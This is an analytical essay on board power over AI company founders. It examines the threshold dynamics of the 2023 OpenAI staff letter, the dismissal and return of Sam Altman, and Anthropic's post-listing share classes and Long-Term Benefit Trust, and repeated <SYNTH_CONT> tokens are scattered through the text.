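People have several reasons to wait for others before acting. *Threshold Models of Social Influence* (2009) mentions a desire to associate with a cause and a tendency to judge its chances by how many others have joined. Employees with shares have another reason. If they expect most of their colleagues to leave, they will also expect their shares to lose most of their value, so they have less to lose by leaving too.

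A prominent person's choice can influence many others. 凤凰网科技 reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said Murati was watching which way the wind blew without realising she was the wind. If Murati had publicly supported the dismissal, some of her colleagues might have waited for more signatures before adding their own.

The board can best influence the letter at the start. In the example, a good explanation could stop it at 9 signatures by persuading just one of the first 10 employees to wait. If the board gives the same explanation after 60 people have signed, even persuading the other 40 not to sign would leave the letter with majority support. To undo that majority, the board would have to persuade people to withdraw their names, which is harder than persuading them not to sign. A weak explanation could also backfire by convincing undecided staff that the board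 had no good reason.

Platformer wrote that the board's silence had made Altman the hero of the story, but that he would have won anyway. The second claim is hard to support under the threshold model. If OpenAI's staff had thresholds like those in the example, a small change in what they knew on the first day could have changed the outcome. But an explanation from the board would have made little difference if several hundred of them would have signed regardless. Nobody measured their thresholds, so we can't tell from the final number of signatures which was the case.

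### Whether the threat to leave is credible

A threat to resign works best when the people making it would be no worse off if they left. In 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed by text that all of OpenAI's staff could have jobs at a new Microsoft subsidiary with the same compensation. Murati testified that Google's DeepMind and Musk's AI companies also tried aggressively to hire OpenAI's people during the crisis, according to Financial Express' *My concern with Sam was…*.

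But most rivals want star researchers more than they want accountants or recruiters, and few could hire a whole company's staff at once. A new job may also pay less than it appears to. Suppose an engineer will receive $2 million in shares if she stays another three years. If a rival matches her salary but doesn't replace the shares, she gives up $2 million by moving.

But if she expects the company to collapse and her shares to lose 90% of their value, she gives up only $200,000 by leaving. The threat therefore becomes more credible as more people believe it. It also doesn't require all the staff to have somewhere to go, because losing a few dozen key researchers could delay the next model. Still, signing a letter is much easier than resigning, and because Altman returned within days, most of those who signed never had to decide whether to give up their shares and leave.

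Job offers from rivals can hurt the leader as well as the board, because a researcher who leaves for Google hasn't followed her old boss. Murati asked Nadella to show public support for a united OpenAI team because she feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Musk. A leader who wants to keep the team together has a reason to settle quickly, and directors who understand this can ask for concessions, such as new limits on the leader's power.

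### What the board expects

If directors foresee a revolt, they might not try to dismiss the leader. Suppose they value a successful change of leader at $10 billion and think a failed attempt would cost the company $5 billion. If they put the chance of success at 30%, the expected result is 0.3 × $10 billion − 0.7 × $5 billion, a loss of $0.5 billion, so they do nothing. At 40%, they expect a gain of $1 billion, so they go ahead. These figures are invented, and directors worried about a catastrophe wouldn't reason only in dollars, but the example shows how a modest change in directors' expectations could decide whether they act.

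Directors don't always foresee a revolt. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that OpenAI's board may have misjudged the power of staff and Microsoft because it was far from the employees' daily work and had no ordinary shareholders to warn it. If so, the board learned how weak it was only when it lost. Most of the directors who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman then left the board, so the lesson is more useful to directors of other companies, who can now see what might happen if they dismiss a well-supported leader.

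Directors who expect resistance can also improve their chances of winning by finding a successor, gathering evidence and preparing an explanation before they act. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and director who played a major role in Altman's removal, spent months gathering evidence beforehand, according to testimony reported in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026). That may mean he expected strong resistance, but careful directors would want evidence before dismissing even an unpopular chief executive.

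Preparing takes time, and consulting staff or investors increases the risk that the leader will find out. Waiting also weakens the board's position if the leader's support is growing. Altman testified that he had refused to let Musk control OpenAI at the start, partly because he had seen that leaders of start-ups rarely give up power over a successful company. Directors who share that view should agree on limits on the leader's power early, while they can still insist on them.

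### What would count as evidence

The strongest version of the conclusion is that a board cannot dismiss a well-supported leader. One clear case of a founder with similar support who was dismissed and never came back would refute it. Altman's return doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's board gave staff little explanation and the interim chief executive it chose worked to bring him back. The claim would be more convincing if a board failed even after explaining its decision and winning over the senior managers.

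A more modest conclusion is that a board can dismiss such a leader, but only by doing great damage to the company. Testing this would require knowing how many people left after a dismissal, how long their departure delayed the next model, and how much less investors would then pay for the company's shares. It would also require estimating what would have happened if the leader had stayed. The OpenAI case doesn't provide these figures because Altman was away for only five days. If this conclusion is right, a board still has real authority in the most serious cases, because directors who believe that a leader may cause a catastrophe can decide to dismiss them even if half the staff would leave.

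Directors may also leave a leader unchallenged because they expect to lose, even when a dismissal would have succeeded. This is hard to detect because directors who are satisfied with a leader don't challenge them either. Board minutes, private messages or testimony could show that directors wanted to dismiss someone but gave up because they feared a revolt. Comparing how boards treat popular and unpopular chief executives who have done the same thing would also help. OpenAI's directors did challenge Altman, but directors who saw what happened next may be deterred.

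## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal reversed in five days

### Six directors and four votes

OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members in the autumn of 2023. Altman and Brockman ran the company, and Ilya Sutskever was its chief scientist. The other three worked elsewhere and owned no shares in OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

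The board had shrunk to six because three directors had resigned that year and nobody had replaced them. Dismissing the chief executive therefore took four votes instead of the five that a board of nine would have needed. OpenAI's bylaws also let a majority of directors remove another director without warning or a formal meeting, so Altman could not stop them by withholding his consent. But Sutskever and the three outside directors had exactly four votes, so if any of them had sided with Altman and Brockman, the board would have split three to three.

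The directors began discussing Altman's removal earlier that autumn, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). Some senior executives had cautiously complained to them about him, fearing what would happen if he found out. This account comes from unnamed people who knew the directors' thinking.

Sutskever later testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati, as Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports. At the board's request, he prepared a document, 52 pages long by his account, alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". The New Yorker reported in 2026 that he had assembled about 70 pages of messages on Altman and Brockman, and the material on Brockman may account for the difference. Sutskever also had a personal grievance, because OpenAI had reduced his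 responsibilities in October 2023.

That same month Altman tried to get Toner off the board. She had co-written a paper that criticised some of OpenAI's safety practices, and Altman objected that this would look bad while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that he then misrepresented directors' views to one another, allegedly telling some that McCauley had said "Helen's obviously got to go", which McCauley disputed. OpenAI responded that this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection".

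Whatever Altman said, his attempt to remove Toner gave the directors a reason to hurry. If he had replaced her with an ally, they would no longer have had four votes.

### From Friday noon to Tuesday night

The directors dismissed Altman on a video call at about noon, San Francisco time, on Friday, November 17. They told Brockman within half an hour. OpenAI (2023) then announced that a review by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. OpenAI named Murati interim chief executive, predicted a "seamless transition", and said Brockman would no longer chair the board but would keep his job and report to her.

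Brockman resigned that evening, writing "based on today's news, I quit" (Gizmodo, 2023). Three senior researchers also left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had very little notice of the dismissal, and other investors were just as unprepared.

On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the cause was "a breakdown in communication" between Altman and the board. An internal memo also ruled out malfeasance. Altman was working from home in what he called a "sort of government-in-exile", according to the New Yorker investigation quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. Altman has said he was at first ready to accept the dismissal, but he also told the magazine that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital wanted him back, and other investors tried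 to arrange his return. The directors agreed in principle to resign, but the deadline passed without a deal.

On Sunday, November 19, Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, mediated. That weekend the directors also looked for other ways to keep the company going. They discussed a merger with Anthropic in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership, but the two companies did not merge. Sutskever later confirmed the talks in court. Two technology executives reportedly turned down offers to lead OpenAI. On Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, to replace Murati, who had been trying to rehire Altman. Dozens of employees announced that they were resigning.

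By Monday Microsoft had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. By one count, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees (about 97%) signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signers included Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

Many of these employees also stood to lose money. Thrive was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale at risk. Shares worth $1 million at that price would have been worth about $340,000 at the $29 billion valuation used in a sale earlier in 2023.

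The two sides reached a deal late on Tuesday, November 21, and Altman returned as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became board chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. D'Angelo stayed, partly because the departing directors wanted someone there who would remember what had happened.

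The directors won some concessions. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, Altman accepted an outside investigation, and the directors refused to give him the statement he wanted clearing him of wrongdoing. But Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, less than four months later.

### The directors' reasons and Altman's answers

Toner gave a fuller account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and sometimes "outright lying". She gave these examples:

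- He did not tell the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The directors learned about it on Twitter, as Hetzner reported in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).
- He did not tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- He gave the board inaccurate information, on several occasions, about the few formal safety processes that OpenAI had.

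Later testimony from Shivon Zilis, who was on the board when ChatGPT was released, gives some support to Toner's account of the release. Zilis said the board "voiced extreme concern" about going ahead "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

OpenAI had answers to two of the three examples. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist in 2024 that ChatGPT began as a research project, built on a model that had already been available for more than eight months. OpenAI told Axios that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly and had always meant this to be temporary. These answers give innocent reasons for what Altman did but don't explain why he didn't tell the directors.

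The complaint about safety processes is more serious, and Murati's testimony makes it more credible. She said under oath that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Toner and Murati described different events, since Toner was talking about false information given to directors and Murati about a false statement to an executive. But both accounts concern whether people responsible for safety could believe what Altman told them about it.

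Former directors Toner and McCauley reported in The Economist in May 2024 that senior executives had privately accused Altman of creating "a toxic culture of lying". Two years later, jurors heard the phrase in a former director's recorded testimony, according to *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026).

The directors, then, dismissed Altman mainly because they could not oversee a chief executive whose reports they did not trust. Toner told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that they were not getting the information they needed to make sure the company was doing the right thing (*Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*). Directors who think a chief executive's reports may be false can check everything themselves, approve decisions blindly or replace the chief executive.

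Altman has never accepted this description of himself. According to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, during the negotiations over his return he offered to apologise publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for Toner's removal. The directors worried that an apology for one incident would make it look like the only reason for his dismissal. On another call, when they pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception, he reportedly replied, "I can't change my personality." He told the New Yorker that he did not remember saying this.

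In court in 2026, Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he was completely trustworthy and listed the directors' accusations. Gold and Delouya report that Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it. OpenAI had defended him in 2023 by saying that his senior team unanimously asked for him back, which it took as a sign that he was an effective leader who was open to other views. Some members of that team had complained about him, so the team's request is weaker evidence of his character than OpenAI suggested.

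### The law firm's review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the outside investigation, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust between Altman and the board. It did not find that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had caused the dismissal.

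The findings are compatible with Toner's account, although people often cite them as proof that the dismissal had nothing to do with safety. She claimed that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it, including about safety, not that a particular model was dangerous. One would expect that to lead to a loss of trust.

The review also criticised the directors for rushing, giving important partners no warning, and not letting Altman respond to their concerns. According to its summary, the directors had not expected to destabilise the company.

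OpenAI never released a full report, and the New Yorker reported in 2026 that WilmerHale had not written one. Altman told the magazine that the new directors had received spoken briefings, but somebody involved disputed this. The public therefore cannot check how the firm weighed Sutskever's document or the executives' complaints. The firm was also working for a board that had taken office as part of the deal to bring Altman back. Events support the criticism that the old directors acted hastily, but the judgement that Altman's conduct did not require his removal rests on evidence that outsiders have not seen.

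### Why two of Altman's critics signed

Murati and Sutskever had both helped build the case against Altman, and within four days both had signed a letter demanding his return. Both said under oath that they had feared for the company's survival. Sutskever called switching sides a "Hail Mary" and said, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," according to Observer's *Ilya Sutskever Sheds New Light on OpenAI’s Power Struggle in Musk-Altman Case* (2026).

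Neither withdrew their criticism of Altman. Sutskever testified in 2026 that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building AI safely. Their signatures therefore meant that they thought a company with Altman was better than no company, and are poor evidence that either trusted him.

Sutskever also had more to lose than the other three directors. He testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when the company was valued at $852 billion. The same fraction would have been worth around $700 million at the price of the share sale pending in November 2023. He was the only one of the four with both shares and colleagues at the company, and the only one who did not hold out. But he said nothing to suggest that money changed his mind, and he also had many friends at OpenAI and had spent eight years building it.

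Sutskever was also poorly informed during the crisis. He avoided the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire OpenAI's people. He later agreed that the dismissal "seemed rushed".

Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025) reports that many of the screenshots in Sutskever's document came from Murati. The directors were counting on her to calm the staff while they looked for a permanent chief executive. When she demanded an explanation instead, they felt they couldn't answer fully in front of her colleagues without revealing that she had supplied some of their most detailed evidence.

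Field thinks the documents shown at the trial mostly make Murati's own story more confusing (*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*). According to Field, Murati wrote up long-standing frustrations with Altman's management, his lack of transparency and his chaotic priorities in 2022, and a year later hers was the first name on the letter.

The two can be reconciled, since an executive may want the board to restrain a chief executive without wanting it to dismiss him, and may give directors evidence without knowing how they will use it. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) goes further, portraying Murati as doubting, much as Sutskever did, that Altman was the right person to lead the company to AGI. If Hao is right, Murati still had these doubts about Altman when she changed her mind about what to do.

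### Testimony without a finding

Much of the sworn evidence exists because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity by turning it into a profit-seeking business. He asked the court to remove both from their posts and to award $150 billion in damages to OpenAI's nonprofit. The trial took place in Oakland in the spring of 2026. Jurors heard from several people involved in the dismissal, including Toner and McCauley (Fortune, 2026).

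The nine jurors took less than two hours to reject the case unanimously. They found that Musk had sued too late, since he had three years to bring one claim and two to bring another. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk said he would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that a separate question of whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law was still open at the time.

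The verdict therefore does not settle whether Altman was honest with his directors, which the jury was not asked to decide. The jury also did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. The witnesses could have been prosecuted for lying, so their testimony is better evidence than anonymous remarks to reporters, but many of them had fallen out with Altman or started companies that compete with his.

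Toner stands by her vote. Asked on The Verge's podcast *Decoder* in November 2026 if she would do it again, she answered "of course" and said the directors had known it would be painful. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that she also argued that we are in a bad position if our hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy. She wants structures that give more people a say. In her view, replacing Altman with a more honest chief executive would have solved only part of the problem.

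### How the five premises fare

The general argument that a well-supported leader can resist the board starts from the claim that a dismissal is useful only if the company still functions afterwards. OpenAI's directors mostly behaved as if they agreed. They approached Anthropic, tried several possible successors and appointed Shear, none of which would make sense if they were content to let the company fail. Sutskever said he switched sides to save it.

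After Sutskever switched sides, the other three directors still had a majority on the four-person board that remained without Altman and Brockman. They could have kept Shear as CEO and let people resign. They gave in even though they still had every legal power they had used on Friday, which makes this a clear example of formal authority without real authority.

The next premise is that most of an AI company's value depends on staff who can leave and on outsiders' money and computing power. The case supports the part about staff, because no plausible successor could have run OpenAI with the 25 or so employees who did not sign the letter. It is less informative about computing power. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's servers but never had to decide whether to switch them off, because offering jobs to the staff was enough. Thrive's money mattered mainly through its effect on the employees, who were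 about to receive it.

The 745 signatures are weaker evidence than they first appear for the premise that staff and investors will side with a well-supported leader. The letter came on Monday, the fourth day, after the board had appointed an outsider and Microsoft had offered every employee an alternative. By then, refusing to sign was probably riskier than signing, since Altman might soon be back and could see whose names were missing. Toner later said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him. Nobody can tell how many signed for that reason, but any who did make the letter a less reliable measure of his popularity.

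Executives' complaints before the dismissal also suggest that Altman had less support among senior staff in October than the November letter implied. The premise may therefore be true in a form that should worry directors more: a leader doesn't need deep support before a dismissal if the dismissal itself frightens people into supporting him.

The threat to leave was credible chiefly because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and computers to run it on, so a team that moved there could have resumed work faster than at almost any other company. Brockman and three researchers resigned on Friday, and dozens more people resigned after Shear's appointment. This shows that some people were willing to leave, but those who resigned were a small fraction of the 745.

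OpenAI's directors did not foresee the staff revolt that followed Altman's firing. They announced a seamless transition, assumed Brockman would stay and put Murati in charge. A person close to them told Bloomberg that they had not expected staff to rally to Altman so quickly. Toner's remark in 2026 that they knew it would be painful doesn't contradict this, because they could have expected an ugly fight and still thought they would win.

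Her willingness to do it again is also mild evidence that a defeat like this one won't frighten directors into silence. But she no longer has a seat on OpenAI's board to lose. A better test would be whether a sitting director who knows what happened in 2023 would still challenge a popular chief executive.

### What an early explanation might have changed

On Friday, the directors could have told people something more specific than "not consistently candid", which could have meant almost anything. The best example was probably Altman's statement to Murati about the safety review. It was a single event, staff could have checked it by asking the lawyers, and it concerned the mission that many employees had joined OpenAI to pursue.

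The directors stayed vague about their reasons partly to protect the people who had confided in them. That was a decent reason, but they should have planned for it. Before the vote, they could have asked Murati whether she would stand by her evidence in front of the staff. If she had agreed, the board would have had a credible interim chief executive who could explain the dismissal. If she had refused, they would have known not to give her the job, and perhaps to delay the dismissal.

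Nadella also needed an explanation. He testified that he never received a clear one, and he called the episode "amateur city", Observer reports. If the board had shown him the evidence on Friday morning, he might have tried to talk the directors out of firing Altman, or warned Altman. But he might also have waited a week before offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, and their threat to leave would have been much weaker without that offer.

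Altman's offer to apologise gave the directors another chance to make their case to staff. He would have been admitting that he had misrepresented colleagues, and staff would have had more reason to believe that than anything the board told them. The directors were right that a single apology would understate their case, but they could have accepted it and said in the same announcement that they had other reasons for dismissing him.

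None of this would have rescued the share sale. Employees who cared mainly about the proceeds would still have wanted Altman back, because on Friday night his return was what made the sale most likely to go ahead, and investors would have had the same reason to press for it. So an explanation would probably not have kept the staff from protesting, but it didn't have to persuade all of them. If Murati and Sutskever had publicly stood by the decision, Shear or another successor might have had a few weeks to show that OpenAI could carry on.

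### Loyalty or reasonable doubt

The staff may have wanted the decision reversed because they thought the board had made a mistake, rather than out of greed or devotion to Altman. The board had dismissed a successful chief executive, given one vague phrase as the reason, and then assured employees through the company's managers that he had done nothing seriously wrong. An employee who knew only that much could sensibly reach that conclusion.

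A good deal of evidence supports this. Murati and Nadella both asked for reasons and got no satisfactory ones, though they were better placed to get them than almost any engineer. Shear, whom the board had chosen, said he would investigate why it had dismissed Altman. The journalist Kara Swisher called the directors "a clod of a board" and saw no legitimate reason for them to question Altman's candour. Marcus replies in *Kara Swisher, Sam Altman, and the OpenAI Board* that all the evidence since has favoured the directors. The trial has strengthened his case, but Swisher's criticism of how they handled the dismissal also holds up. Even if the directors were right about Altman, they may have given his employees no good reason to agree with them.

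Doubt alone does not explain the letter's demands, however, because people who only lack an explanation usually ask for one. OpenAI's staff demanded that the directors resign and that Altman return, just after Shear had taken over and promised to investigate. They could have given him a month, but most seem to have thought the company would not last that long. They may have been right, since rivals were recruiting and the share sale was in doubt.

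The staff's behaviour after they learned more does not settle the matter either. Toner gave her reasons publicly in May 2024, and no similar revolt against Altman followed. His employees may have been loyal all along, but by then the company was safe, the share sale had gone through, and the directors who had wanted him gone could no longer offer a replacement. Sutskever left OpenAI that same month, and Murati left later in the year. Staff who had come to share the directors' doubts could also leave much more easily than they could reopen the question of who should run the company.

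## Founders who cannot be outvoted: Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX

Altman had hardly any votes of his own, but he got his job back in 2023 because his staff and Microsoft wanted him. A founder who holds most of the shareholders' votes doesn't need that support. If the directors dismiss him, he can replace them with people who will reappoint him.

Other shareholders cannot outvote Mark Zuckerberg at Meta or Elon Musk at SpaceX. At Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, the seven co-founders together control the shareholders' vote, but a trust chooses most of the directors.

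### Anthropic's five classes of share

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic describes five classes of common stock:

- **Class A** shares carry one vote each. These are the shares that the public can buy.
- **Class F** is a single share that belongs to Founder LLC, a company the co-founders set up. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no claim on profits.
- **Class T** is a single share that belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. It lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the directors, and it also carries no claim on profits.
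- **Class N** shares have the same financial rights as Class A but no vote, except where the law requires one. Most of their holders are business partners.
- **Class E** shares go to employees other than the co-founders. They have no financial value and carry votes only on "certain limited matters".

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's shares after the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Both hold Class N shares, so they have no say in choosing directors despite owning 28% of the company together. If either sells to an unrelated buyer, the shares generally convert to Class A and gain votes. That would dilute the votes of other Class A shareholders but not those of the founders.

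Issuing more Class A shares does not dilute the founders' voting power because the Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that its weight adjusts to stay at 50.1% of all votes. If the Class A shares carry *A* votes in total, the Class F share carries *A* × 0.501/0.499, or about 1.004*A*. With 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share carries about 10.04 billion, and if Anthropic then issues Class A shares carrying another 2 billion votes, that rises to about 12.05 billion.

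Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave its three founders a class of share whose voting power adjusts in a similar way, to keep them at just under half of the votes. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic asked its existing shareholders to approve its founders' arrangement. People who bought shares in the listing had no say in that decision, but they could read the terms before buying.

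The founders' financial stake in Anthropic is much smaller than their share of the votes. In late September 2026, each founder held between 241 and 245 million Class A shares, counting certain stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Together they held about 1.7 billion. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds another 846.8 million shares, all Class N, or roughly 5% of the total. The company therefore had roughly 17 billion shares, of which the founders owned about 10%.

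Each of Anthropic's founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. If they all do so, they will control 50.1% of the general vote with about 2% of the company. Lichtenberg points out that a co-founder could give away as much as 98% and keep a say over the Class F share. Founders with ordinary ten-vote shares usually have to give up control to donate a fortune. Anthropic's founders do not, but they will bear very little of the financial loss if they use their votes badly.

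### How the co-founders cast their vote

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so normally any four of them decide, though some decisions need more than a simple majority. Wise (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Live*, writes that nobody will be able to outvote these seven people, which is true when they agree. The founders can vote their own Class A shares however they like.

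If no majority of the founders agrees, the Class F share's votes are generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes, provided enough Class A shareholders vote. For example, if the Class A votes divide 70 to 30 in favour of a proposal, the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes with 70% of the total. The founders therefore lose control of any question on which they deadlock, which gives them a strong reason to settle disagreements in private.

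With seven founders, a yes-or-no vote can tie only if someone abstains. Once one founder has left, the remaining six could split evenly, leaving the Class A shareholders to decide. Three founders who expected these public shareholders to side with them could therefore force a tie and win without persuading any of the other three.

The Class F share lapses if too few founders remain. Once Founder LLC has had fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes the share back without payment. Five of the seven founders would have to go before this process started, and it would then take about a year and a half. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement.

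Control becomes more concentrated as founders leave. With three remaining, two people could direct 50.1% of the votes. After the share lapses, Class A shareholders will elect the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic will then have a staggered board, with only some seats up for election each year.

### The trust and its trustees

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and the founders control the general vote that elects the other three. But Zinner notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an additional approval. The trustees can therefore fill only three seats on their own, one short of a majority.

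Even before the listing, the trust had the right to elect a majority of the board but did not have that majority for much of 2026. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), describes the board in early October. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust's directors were Reed Hastings, Vas Narasimhan and, by inference, Chris Liddell. The trust had not filled its fourth seat since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so its directors made up half of the board.

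Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would have had in a vote on his own dismissal. On other questions, such as whether to delay a model, Amodei could have outvoted the trust's three directors if the other two directors sided with him. The trust could have prevented this by filling the vacant seat.

Existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms and can be reappointed without limit. They must give advance notice to the board's nominating committee, and KSL reports that Daniela Amodei sits on that committee. An Anthropic executive can serve there because Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from some of its rules on independent directors. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* explains that Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of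 its board. The trust's right to elect directors is meant to make the board more independent, but it also exempts the company from some of the usual independence requirements.

The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier, the legal scholar, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called choosing five people for such a job "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Trustees who choose their own successors may protect the mission for decades, but they may also keep picking people who think as they do, and shareholders can't vote them out.

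Four of the five trustee positions were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

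His criticism matters because the trustees have to judge whether the directors are doing their job. They do not have to understand every AI model, since they can appoint a director who does. But they are further than the directors from the company's daily work, and Aghion and Tirole's model suggests that they will have little real authority if they learn about a problem only from the people they are meant to check.

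Unlike Sutskever and OpenAI's staff in 2023, however, the trustees have no financial stake in the company they oversee. They can make an unpopular decision without losing money if Anthropic's share price falls, which most people at the company can't.

Accounts of the trust sometimes exaggerate its powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says the trust can stop the company's decisions. According to Libnanews, the trust does not run the company day to day or set strategy in the board's place. It has to work through the directors it elects, who owe their duties to the corporation and may refuse to do what the trustees want. If they refuse, the trustees can replace them.

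Before the listing, Anthropic's charter also required the company to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Advance notice of a transfer is useful only if it gives the trustees enough time to persuade their directors to vote against it, or to replace those directors.

### What could end the trust's power

The Class T share has no expiry date and keeps its rights after the founders' share lapses. Under the charter that loops examined, converting it into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholders. loops found no way in the charter to override the trust and concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust also seemed to be party to an unpublished voting agreement that might limit whom it can appoint.

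Mowshowitz read Anthropic's prospectus after it was filed in October and concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if they act with the employees. His conclusion is the best available clue to what the Class E shares are for. Anthropic's phrase "certain limited matters" would fit a vote on changing or overriding the trust. Mowshowitz does not specify in his summary how large a majority of employees the founders would need. Stokel-Walker says the structure is very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

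If Mowshowitz is right, employees' votes could decide a conflict between the founders and the trust. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023 and had to threaten to resign. Anthropic's employees might be able to defend a popular chief executive without risking their jobs. They could also protect the trust by refusing to vote with the founders, without having to organise a letter or find another employer. The personal following of Anthropic's leaders would then give them influence through employees' votes as well as through the threat of departures.

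### Who would win three disputes at Anthropic

If Anthropic's trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei because they thought he was taking reckless risks, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to ask their four directors to do it and replace any who refused. Those four are a majority of the board, so they could dismiss him even if the other three stayed away. The founders could not remove any of the four through the general vote.

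The trust therefore has more formal power, as long as all four of its seats are occupied and nobody withholds the additional approval that one of them needs. But a dismissal might not last. Amodei could remain a director, since the founders control his seat, and organise his return from the board. The founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. Researchers could also threaten to leave, as they did at OpenAI. The trust would be much safer if some of the co-founders supported the dismissal, because the remaining founders might then lack the four votes they needed.

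Suppose public shareholders want faster releases and try to replace the three directors elected by the general vote. Even if every Class A share opposed the founders, the challengers would lose by 49.9% to 50.1%. Anthropic warns public shareholders that they will generally be unable to change the result of a vote "regardless of how they vote". They could win only if the founders deadlocked, and would then gain three of the seven board seats.

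Shareholders who lose such a vote can sell their shares or sue the directors for failing to balance profits against the company's public purpose. The listing made suing easier, because a shareholder in a listed company needs only $2 million in shares to bring such a case, or about 22,500 shares at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. But directors who made an informed and disinterested decision would probably win in court.

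Any four of the other six founders could also direct the Class F share against the chief executive. Unless the decision needed a larger majority, they could vote him off the board and fill his seat. To dismiss him as chief executive, they would still need the vote of at least one of the trust's directors, because the founders elect only three directors and dismissal normally takes four votes when everyone attends.

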